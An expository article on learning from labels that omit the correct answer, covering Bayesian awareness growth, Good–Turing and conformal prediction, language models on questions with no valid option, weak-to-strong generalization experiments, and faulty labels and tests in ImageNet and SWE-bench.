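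A more practical danger is that anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits the existing data perfectly. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's learner loses the classical guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, because an endless stream of false hypotheses, each tailored to the data so far, can keep it from settling. The paper's fix is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. The inspector would then need a fresh test of the strips, such as dipping one in clean water. Requiring new evidence also seems a good rule for a supervisor when someone proposes an off-list answer that fits the labels already collected.

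### What stays fixed when awareness grows

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, came to a similar rule from economics. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out. Their rule applies when a person becomes aware of new ones, and it keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Suppose someone going to the cinema knows that the film will be a thriller or a comedy, and thinks it twice as likely to be in German as in French. On realizing that it could also be a drama, they should still think German twice as likely. The rule does not determine how probable a drama is.

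The film example comes from Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, who argue that the rule fails when the new possibility bears on the comparison between old ones. In another of their examples, a person sees their partner, who is supposedly working late, enter their best friend's house. The person concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Somebody then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. This makes friendship more probable relative to an affair, although the person had considered both from the start.

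The rule can go wrong for the food inspector as well. The odds of 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless depended on the strips. If the strips were contaminated, the results are not evidence about the kitchen, and the odds should return to roughly even. An inspector who kept the old ratio would condemn the restaurant because of a faulty test. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this result by treating the three hypotheses as mutually exclusive accounts of the test results, but a restaurant inspected with bad strips still has either a careful kitchen or a careless one.

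Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible for mutually exclusive theories, and that it holds when the new idea is irrelevant to the comparison. So a supervisor who adds a class can sometimes keep the old comparisons, but not if the discovery changes what the old labels meant. If the clinic learned that its doctors had been recording every tumour as pneumonia, it would have to lower its estimate of how common pneumonia is relative to asthma.

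Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all is well defined. To grasp "everything else", a person would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities, which they lack. Steele and Stefánsson concede that this argument may go too far, since people hold opinions about many things they can't spell out. The difficulty is smaller for a labeller, who only needs to notice that an item doesn't fit any of the options.

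### "Other", free text and abstaining

An "other" button gives the labeller a catch-all for each item. A naturalist who recognizes a bat whose name isn't on the list can use the button to say so, and a text box would record the name too. Neither helps when the labeller sees nothing unusual, as with the clinic's doctors, who would still write "pneumonia" in a text box.

Free text also requires someone to decide which descriptions mean the same thing. An "other" button avoids that work by putting every unlisted species into one category, which might contain one new species or twenty.

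An abstention is harder to interpret. A labeller may decline because two listed answers seem equally good or because none of them fits. The same ambiguity arises with the patients that exploratory machine learning sets aside. Separate buttons for "cannot tell" and "none of these" would distinguish the two cases and take little effort to add.

The wording of a catch-all option may also affect accuracy, at least for a language model. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes a test of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on five-option mathematics problems where the last option was always correct. The model's accuracy was 17% when that option read "Something else" and 32% when it read "None of the above". With eleven options, accuracy was 11% and 12%, respectively.

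### Estimating how much remains unseen

Free-text labels, unlike a menu, make it possible to estimate how likely the next case is to be of a kind nobody has recorded yet. Suppose labellers describe 1,000 cases in their own words, and 30 of those cases are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a new kind is then 30/1,000, or 3%.

To see why, imagine 1,001 cases in random order. The last case is of a new kind exactly when its kind occurs only once among all 1,001. Each case is equally likely to come last, so the chance of a new kind is the expected share of cases whose kind occurs only once. The first 1,000 cases give a good estimate of that share.

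This reasoning assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. That assumption fails if the clinic opens a branch in another country or a new infection arrives. The estimate does not give the number of missing kinds, but there are probably many, because a single kind that made up 3% of cases would almost certainly have appeared among the first 1,000.

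Now suppose the same labellers have to choose from a menu of ten common diagnoses. They give each of the 30 unusual patients whichever diagnosis seems closest. Each diagnosis ends up with dozens of patients, so none occurs only once, and the Good–Turing estimate falls from 3% to zero even though the patients are the same. With a very long menu, some diagnoses might still occur only once, but these would only help estimate how often labellers will choose menu entries they haven't used yet.

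Adding an "other" button does not fix the estimate, because all 30 patients would then share one label. The button usefully records that 3% of patients so far did not fit the menu, but it does not show whether the next unusual patient will have a condition that one of those 30 already had.

Free-text labels can make the estimate too high or too low. If 15 of the 30 unique labels are misspellings of common diseases, the estimate should be about 1.5%. If the doctors write "pneumonia" for every tumour, cancer never appears as a separate kind. The calculation applies only to kinds that the labellers can tell apart, so a low estimate is reassuring only to someone who already trusts the labellers' observations and instruments.

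### Prediction sets that allow for a new label

A recent method for classifiers uses the same count. Conformal prediction gives each new item a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the item's label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The program tries each label on the new item, measures how odd the pairing looks compared with the labelled examples, and keeps the labels that don't look too odd.

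The usual coverage guarantee assumes that the program's list of possible labels is complete. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how an incomplete list limits coverage, the probability that the predicted set contains the correct label. A set of familiar labels can't contain a new one, so coverage can't exceed the probability that the next label is familiar. In one of the paper's examples, there is an even chance after 100 observations that the next label will be new, so a method designed for 90% coverage achieves at most 50%.

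Their solution adds a "joker" to the set, which stands for every label not seen so far. To decide when to include it, the program tests the hypothesis that the item's label is new. The simplest version of the test adds one to both the number of labels seen exactly once and the number of observations, then divides the first by the second. With the 30 unique cases above, this gives 31/1,001, or about 3.1%. If the developer allows less than a 3.1% chance of wrongly leaving out the joker, every prediction set must include it.

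A better version also uses the item's features. The program scores how ordinary each item looks compared with the kinds that have occurred more than once, and counts only the unique cases that look at least as ordinary as the new item. If only 4 of the 30 do, the figure drops to 5/1,001, or about 0.5%, and the program can probably leave the joker out. When there is strong evidence against all the familiar labels, it can return the joker alone.

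Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, aiming for 80% coverage. The program learned from samples of 2,000 to 6,000 photographs. With the smaller samples, many test faces belonged to people who were not in the sample, and the standard method covered less than 80%. The method with the joker reached its target at every sample size. A program could achieve coverage by putting every label and the joker in every set, so they also measured the size of the sets and how often the joker appeared. Using the rarest labels only for training, and not for calibrating the sets, made the sets smaller.

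The guarantee depends on exchangeability, as Good–Turing does, and it applies to the labels supervisors write down. If the clinic's doctors record a tumour as pneumonia, a prediction set that contains only "pneumonia" counts as a success.

### Language models when every option is wrong

When a language model is the supervisor, developers can test directly whether it detects that the right answer is missing. They delete the right option from multiple-choice questions and see how the model responds.

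In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions that originally had ten options each. They excluded questions where a remaining option might still count as correct, for example because it gave the same number in another form. The models could reason step by step before answering, and the instructions told them to abstain if no option was valid. The stated scoring was 4 points for a correct answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

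| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Chose a wrong option after the deletion | Same, on questions it had always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column is the most informative because it largely rules out ignorance as an explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 had answered these questions correctly in every repeated run, yet it chose a wrong option about a fifth of the time when the right one was removed. Accuracy on the original questions is also a poor guide to how well a model rejects wrong options. GPT-4.1-mini was almost as accurate as Gemini 3.0 Flash on those questions but accepted a wrong option three times as often.

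Changing the penalty made little difference. Under the original scoring, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 33% with a 2-point penalty and falls to 11% with a half-point penalty. GPT-5-mini's error rate on questions it reliably solved stayed close to 13% under all three penalties. Telling the models that the list might contain no valid answer helped much more. Without that warning, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on questions it reliably solved rose from 9% to 31%.

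Mathematics may be an easy case, since a model can work out the answer and check whether it is listed. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets of questions differ in other ways, including the number of options.

Models seem much less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. When the other choices were drawn at random from the rest of the dataset, the models picked it 93% to 100% of the time. When the other choices were the plausible wrong ones supplied with each example, the rate was 79% to 88% for general-knowledge questions and 7% to 37% for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A real label menu is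 more like the second kind of list, since whoever wrote it chose options that suit most of the items.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, asked models questions about videos with the right answer removed from the options. They either added a "none of the above" option, told the model that it could reject all the options, or gave no hint. On one set of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that the answer was missing 60.6%, 52.6% and 1.4% of the time respectively, and GPT-4o did so 31.0%, 28.0% and 1.0% of the time. Most of the smaller models never noticed without a hint. These models are no longer current, but the size of the drop suggests that a supervisor given only a list of labels may not warn that the correct one is missing.

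Asking the models to check each option against the video helped. Qwen3-VL's rate of choosing "none of the above" rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, though its accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by about three points. Showing the models more frames of each video made them better at picking the right answer when it was listed but worse at detecting when it was missing. Wang and colleagues repeated one frame several times, which barely changed the results, so they ruled out input length as the main cause. They suggest that richer evidence makes it easier for a model to match the video to some option but doesn't prompt it to check whether the right answer is listed.

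In the mathematics test, a model that abstained had often worked out the answer, and a text box would have let it give that answer. When nobody has the answer, an "other" pile, a Good–Turing estimate or a joker can only indicate that something may be missing. The food inspector could tell from five improbable results that something might be missing, but still had to think of the test strips.

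## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A student model that was trained extensively before it received any labels might have learned something its supervisor did not, and could then give an answer that the supervisor would never have offered. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones to see whether the students would surpass their supervisors. The small models stood in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves.

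### The 2023 experiments

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had all been pretrained to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. For each task, Burns and colleagues prepared three models.

- The supervisor was a small model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on correct labels. It then labelled a fresh set of examples.
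- The student was a large model that they fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
- The ceiling was another copy of the large model that they fine-tuned on correct labels, to estimate how well the student could have done.

They scored each student by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only matches its supervisor has recovered none of that gap.

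The tasks were chess puzzles with one best move, reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred), and 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense.

| Task | What a label could be | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best added technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Yes or no | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
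| Chess puzzles | Any move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Clear gains, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | Either of two replies | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

The technique that worked best on the language tasks rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. For the largest students, the training target became a weighted average of the supervisor's label (one quarter) and the student's own answer rounded to yes or no (three quarters). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 40%. The student's answer rounds to "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.9, or about 23%, and training moves the student further towards "no".

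In chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models of increasing size, each trained on labels from the one before. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the conversation text without the preferences. No technique worked on every task. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

### The right answer was always an option

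These students recovered from labelling errors, but none of the tasks required them to recover from a label format that left out the correct answer. A yes-or-no label can always express the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions by asking whether a given candidate answer was correct, and the candidates included the correct answer. A chess label could be any move. In reward modelling, the preferred reply was always one of the two being compared.

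On the language tasks, the student could not have given an answer outside the list, because its final layer had only two outputs. For example, one dataset originally asked whether one statement implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Burns and colleagues merged the last two possibilities, including in the correct labels, to get a yes-or-no question. A student that could still tell a contradiction from an unrelated statement had no way to express the difference, and would not have scored higher even if it had.

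Reward modelling has a similar limit. The "correct" labels were human labellers' preferences, so a student that recovered the whole performance gap would match those preferences and miss any fault in a reply that all the labellers had missed.

Chess is less clear-cut. A small model gives some probability to every move, but it may have learned nothing about the tactic that makes the best move work. It is hard to say whether a neural network considered that move and rejected it or failed to conceive of the idea behind it. Students of the weakest chess supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, but chess differs from the other tasks in too many ways for this to show that missing concepts were the reason.

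No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to remove a whole class or concept from a weak supervisor's labels and test whether a stronger student restores it. Such an experiment would need a student that can express the missing answer, for example through a spare output or a text box, and correct labels to test it against. The experiments with hidden digits and joggers in the work on exploratory machine learning come close, but there the program had to collect new measurements and had no better-informed student to draw on.

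### Why the student doesn't simply copy

The students' improvement is surprising because the training rewards agreement with the supervisor. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post with almost the same title as the OpenAI paper, describes the puzzle in Bayesian terms. A strong student can presumably consider every hypothesis that its supervisor can, and many more, which should include the hypothesis that the labels come from a process that makes exactly the supervisor's mistakes. This hypothesis predicts the labels better than the truth does, so with enough labels the student should become sure of it and imitate the supervisor.

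The post replies that a larger hypothesis space may still lack a hypothesis that fits the errors. A student who reads a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn to predict the typos. The student instead learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

The post also gives an example in which a weak model thinks a coin is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. If each label comes from a fresh choice between the two hypotheses, the labels look like flips of a fair coin. A stronger model might have many more hypotheses and still not have "fair coin" among them. A commenter objected that the weak model never expects a mixed sequence, so a stronger model that doesn't expect one either has not failed to imitate it. That is true of a single sequence from the weak model, but the post meant the example to represent a training set, which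 contains many separate samples.

The reply only covers errors that the student can't predict, and the post accepts that a strong enough student will learn to predict the supervisor's errors. The post suggests giving each additional label less weight, so that even an unlimited number of labels would have limited total influence.

The experiments contain evidence for both sides. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 more points of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern for small neural networks with plentiful data, in which the student corrects labels early on and too much further training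 can undo the benefit.

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. Tests with artificial errors suggested that students improve more when the errors are hard to imitate.

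When a supervisor's labels leave out the correct answer, the resulting errors can follow a simple rule, such as "call every tumour pneumonia". A strong model can imitate that rule more easily than a small model's scattered mistakes about grammar or ethics, so it is more likely to learn the error.

### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem about what a student gains from the part of the labels it fails to copy. It applies to tasks where the answer is a number. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and "misfit" as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Then

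student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 2.

The theorem has three assumptions. First, the student must be able to represent the true answer exactly. Second, the functions it can represent must form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when developers train only the last linear layer of a network. Third, training must find the function in the set that is closest to the labels.

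The proof uses a triangle. Picture every possible function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. W is the supervisor, T is the truth, and S is the student, the point in the set closest to W. Suppose the angle at S were less than 90 degrees. A small step from S towards T would then bring the student closer to W. Since the set is convex and contains both S and T, that step would stay inside it, and S would not have been the closest point after all. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem, extended to such triangles, gives

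WT² ≥ WS² + ST²

This is the inequality above in a different order.

If a student is flexible enough to fit the labels exactly, its misfit is zero, so the improvement the theorem guarantees is also zero. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version, with extra error terms, for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. This version still assumes that the student can represent the truth, and it requires reversing the usual divergence in training, so that the student's predictions go where the labels normally would.

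Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that in classification, the student's gain cannot exceed a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. Training reduces that disagreement, which lowers the limit on the student's gain.

Disagreement is useful only where the student is right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks. The kind of error therefore matters as much as the amount. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give an example with two cases where the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. In the first, the student cannot represent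 the largest error, so it drops that error and ends with an error of 3. In the second, the student can represent the largest error, so it inherits it and ends with an error of 6, worse than the supervisors.

### Correcting labels and filling gaps

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can outdo its labels in classification. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the labels it learned from. In coverage expansion, it does well on items the supervisor left unlabelled.

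Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude rule for film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can learn this rule perfectly but still be useless on reviews with neither word. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives similar representations to sentences with similar meanings.

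| Share of reviews misclassified | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| By the rule, where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| By the student, on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| By the student, where the rule gave no label | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected labels for negative reviews but not for positive ones, and it did much better than chance on reviews the rule had skipped. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

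Whether the strong model corrects a wrong label depends on the item's neighbours, which for a review are its paraphrases. For example, the weak model might label "It's incredible how dull this film is" as positive but correctly label many paraphrases of it as negative. If the strong model usually treats paraphrases alike, it can't copy the mistake without also getting many of the paraphrases wrong and so disagreeing with their labels.

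Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound for each true class. Let α be the share of the class that the supervisor mislabels, and let c measure how widely the correctly labelled items connect to the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike,

student's error ≤ its disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

If α is 20%, c is 0.8 and disagreement is 20%, the student's error is at most 16%. Coverage expansion works in much the same way, with unlabelled items relying on labelled neighbours.

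The theory assumes that α is below one half for every true class, but α is 100% for a class that the supervisor omits. At the lung clinic, the doctors mislabel all of the cancer patients, so no cancer patient has a correctly labelled neighbour with the same disease. If the doctors had declined to label those patients, the student would still have had no correct cancer labels to extend to them. The student would group the cancer patients together because they are similar, and give the group the wrong name.

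### A supervisor that sees half of the target

A small example shows what can happen when the supervisor misses part of the answer entirely. Suppose a crop's growth depends on light and perhaps also on nitrogen. Let a be +1 in a bright field and −1 in a shady one, and let n be +1 where nitrogen is high and −1 where it is low, with the two independent of each other. Growth is

a + c·n

where c is 1 if this crop responds to nitrogen and 0 if it does not. The supervisor can measure only light, so it labels every field a. The labels are the same whether c is 0 or 1, so, as at the lung clinic, no number of them will change the student's view of c.

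The student can measure both. Its predictions about nitrogen must come from its inductive bias. The table gives the average squared error of four predictions.

| Prediction | Error if c = 0 | Error if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: a | 0 | 1 |
| Student that copies the supervisor: a | 0 | 1 |
| Student that can only scale the sum of a and n: (a + n)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Student that assumes nitrogen matters: a + n | 1 | 0 |

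The third row comes from training. In this example, light and nitrogen mattered equally in everything the student saw before, so it learned a single feature for "good growing conditions", a + n, and can only choose its weight. A weight of one half brings the student closest to the supervisor's labels. If c is 1, the student's error is 1/2 and the supervisor's is 1, so the student gains 1/2. If c is 0, the supervisor is exactly right and the student loses 1/2.

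This student also satisfies Charikar and colleagues' theorem when c is 1, with a misfit of 1/2 and a gain of 1/2. When c is 0, its misfit is still 1/2, but the theorem does not apply because the student cannot represent the truth. A developer cannot tell from the labels which case this is.

A student could hedge by predicting a + n/2, which has an error of 1/4 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, this is better on average than copying the supervisor. But the labels give no evidence about how likely each case is, so the odds would have to come from knowledge about crops.

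Pretraining can be a good source of knowledge that a supervisor lacks. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse a student that supplies something its supervisor could not learn. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both the language's own vocabulary and grammar and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful everywhere. The supervisor learns only the language, but the student already has the reasoning from pretraining. They prove that one step of training on the supervisor's labels can teach the student the language without erasing the reasoning.

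This is the closest theoretical result to an off-list answer that comes from inductive bias. It corresponds to the crop example with c fixed at 1, because Moniri and Hassani assume that the task needs reasoning. They prove that both skills leave a trace in the student's weights, but not that its answers combine them correctly, and they warn that too much training on the labels could make it forget the harder skill. In a simpler linear model, they find that the benefit of pretraining grows with the square of the correlation between what the student learned in pretraining and the true answer. When that correlation was low, their simulated student never beat a well-tuned supervisor.

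The OpenAI students had an unusually helpful inductive bias because their pretraining text came from people who could do many of the tasks well. It included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, well above beginner level. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the results, because a model with superhuman knowledge would not have seen that knowledge written down. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a model pretrained on unlabeled images. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so it did not need to have seen the answers during pretraining. However, it was sorting images into classes that AlexNet already had.

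### Asking the student to improve the labels

If training on weak labels risks copying their errors, a developer could instead show the strong model some of those labels and ask it to write better ones. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) call this refinement in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. In one experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model answered John Wayne, in pirate style. The stronger model, GPT-3.5, was given other weak labels in its prompt and wrote a new answer that kept the pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman. A copy of GPT-3.5 trained directly on the weak labels did worse. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it gave a pirate greeting and no rhymes.

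They model the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and the weak labels as faulty examples of the concept that the developer wants. Direct training is then a compromise between two biased sources, the weak labels and the strong model's original habits. If each has a squared bias of 1 and the training weighs them equally, the error is at least 1/2, however many labels are used. Relying entirely on one source keeps all of that source's bias.

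Refinement does better in this model, but the same group later found that it also has an error that more data cannot remove (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*). The strong model has to infer the intended concept from faulty examples, so it usually leaves some probability on the wrong concepts. The paper describes an idealized procedure that would converge on the right answer, though it may be impractical for real language models.

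Both papers assume that the strong model already has the right concept and that the weak labels point to it. The pirate labels do point to the right concept, since anyone can recognize the style despite the factual mistakes. The clinic's labels point only to asthma and pneumonia, so they would give a strong model no reason to think the doctors wanted it to diagnose lung cancer, even if it knew all about the disease.

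### What a few correct labels can settle

Li and Cai analyse a general setting with one or more supervisors, a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, and unlimited unlabelled examples. Even if a developer knows exactly how each supervisor turns the truth into labels, the labels do not determine any part of the truth to which no supervisor responds. Adding or removing that part leaves every label unchanged, as in the nitrogen example.

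They also prove that, under mild conditions, a developer without correct labels can know a student's gain for every supervisor exactly when the student's trained predictions contain nothing from the part that all of the supervisors miss. In the crop example, a student meets this condition if it copies a, and its gain is then certain to be zero. A student that predicts (a + n)/2 does not meet it, and its gain could be +1/2 or −1/2. So if a student's predictions do contain something from the part its supervisors missed, the developer needs outside evidence to know whether this has helped.

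A developer who does not know how a supervisor arrived at its labels can face the same problem even when the supervisor responds to everything that matters. In another of Li and Cai's examples, u, v and z are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth might be either of two opposite formulas.

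| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | +3 |

If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor is right about v, and the student does worse by ignoring v. If the truth is the opposite, the supervisor has v backwards, and ignoring v helps. The developer sees the same labels and student in both cases, so without correct labels, any method of judging whether the student has improved will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The example also has a second supervisor for which the gains are reversed, so choosing the more trustworthy supervisor is no easier.

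In the crop example, a few correct labels can be enough to decide whether nitrogen matters. The developer could measure actual growth in some fields, subtract a, multiply by n and average the results to estimate c. If random variation in growth has a standard deviation of 1, then 16 fields give an estimate with a standard error of 1/4. A developer who concludes that nitrogen matters only when the estimate is above 1/2 would then be wrong about 2% of the time.

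In general, the number of correct labels needed to tell a gain from a loss grows with the variance of the noise and shrinks with the square of the gain's size, so a gain half as large takes four times as many labels. Judging many supervisors at once takes more labels if they raise different questions. In Li and Cai's simulations, going from 2 supervisors to 256 raised the number of correct labels needed from 175 to 749 when the questions were independent, but the number stayed at about 100 to 110 when all the supervisors raised the same question.

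When n correct labels are used to choose the best mixture of supervisors, the choice is imperfect and adds error. This extra error is roughly the noise variance times d/n, where d measures how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved. For nine supervisors, d is at most 8, so with a noise variance of 1, 400 correct labels would keep the extra error to about 0.02.

These formulas apply to squared error and to students that are linear in their labels, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear in the labels, but one result from the OpenAI experiments suggests that weak and correct labels can work together in large models. On a selection of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy using the pretrained model's internal features, and 78% when the model had first trained on the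 weak labels. A model fully fine-tuned on correct labels reached 82%. Burns and colleagues did not try to find how few correct labels would be enough.

The correct labels also have to come from a source that can identify answers the supervisor leaves out, such as a scan or a patient's later history at the clinic, and they have to include cases where one of those answers is correct. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 100 patients has about a 90% chance of including no one with it, however accurate the scans are.

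## Answer keys and software tests that mark correct answers wrong

Researchers can find correct answers that a set of labels leaves out by taking the items where a capable model disagrees with the labels and asking people which is right. They did this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that was a central test of image recognition for nearly a decade. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 classes. ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a class, then asked people whether each picture showed it.

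Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found several faults in ImageNet's labels. A photograph of a desk with a monitor, keyboard and mouse might carry only the label "monitor". People judged each proposed label without seeing the alternatives, so they accepted "quill" for a feather boa. Some classes were duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Beyer and colleagues had a varied group of models propose labels for each image, then asked five people whether each proposed label applied. About 29% of the images they relabelled showed several objects or fitted synonymous classes. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any accepted label. By this standard, the original labels were right for 90.0% of the images, and the two best models, which had learned from labels of the same kind, were right for just over 90.5%.

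Some leading image models had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet was likely to have recorded. For example, a photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so several labels can be correct. A model choosing at random among the correct answers would match the original label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time.

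Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a newer model made on 20,000 of the images. An earlier panel had already accepted multiple labels for these images. Their panel of five decided that 298 of the 676 (44%) should not count as mistakes, because the model was right, the picture was unclear or the label was faulty. In one case, the model had called an unbaked bagel a bagel, and the image was labeled "dough". But about 40% of the remaining mistakes were ones that most people would not make, such as taking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

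Accepting several labels per image helps only when the right answer is among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "syringe" also shows a chinchilla, which the model called a hamster. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, so the model could not have named the animal correctly.

Neither team could find wrong labels that the models had learned to reproduce. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without checking it whenever all their models agreed with it, which happened for roughly 25,000 images. Vasudevan and colleagues list the same gap as a limitation of their review.

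### How hidden tests grade a code change

Software tests are short programs that run a piece of code, check the result and label the code pass or fail. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses them to grade AI models on real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue, a user's report of a bug or missing feature, that a developer has already resolved by changing the code.

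The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the developer's fix. It writes its own change, called a patch, and the benchmark runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The tests in the first group failed on the old code and passed after the developer's fix. Those in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and they show whether the patch has broken something else. The patch has to pass every test in both groups.

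The tests are the supervisor here, and developers wrote most of them to confirm one particular fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that collections of coding problems normally check only that the developer's fix passes and the old code fails before including a problem. This check shows that a passing answer exists, but a different correct fix might still fail.

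OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 problems, with three assigned to each. They flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three reported a serious fault, and drew the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

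### Why a strong model kept failing

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were limiting the scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

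Material faults turned up in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% the tests were narrow, enforcing implementation details that weren't in the issue. In 18.8% they were wide, checking for functions nobody had asked for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One narrow test concerns pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase, and a user complained that the diagrams ignored the type hints programmers add to show, for example, that a value is text. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function with that name. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, or in no separate function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

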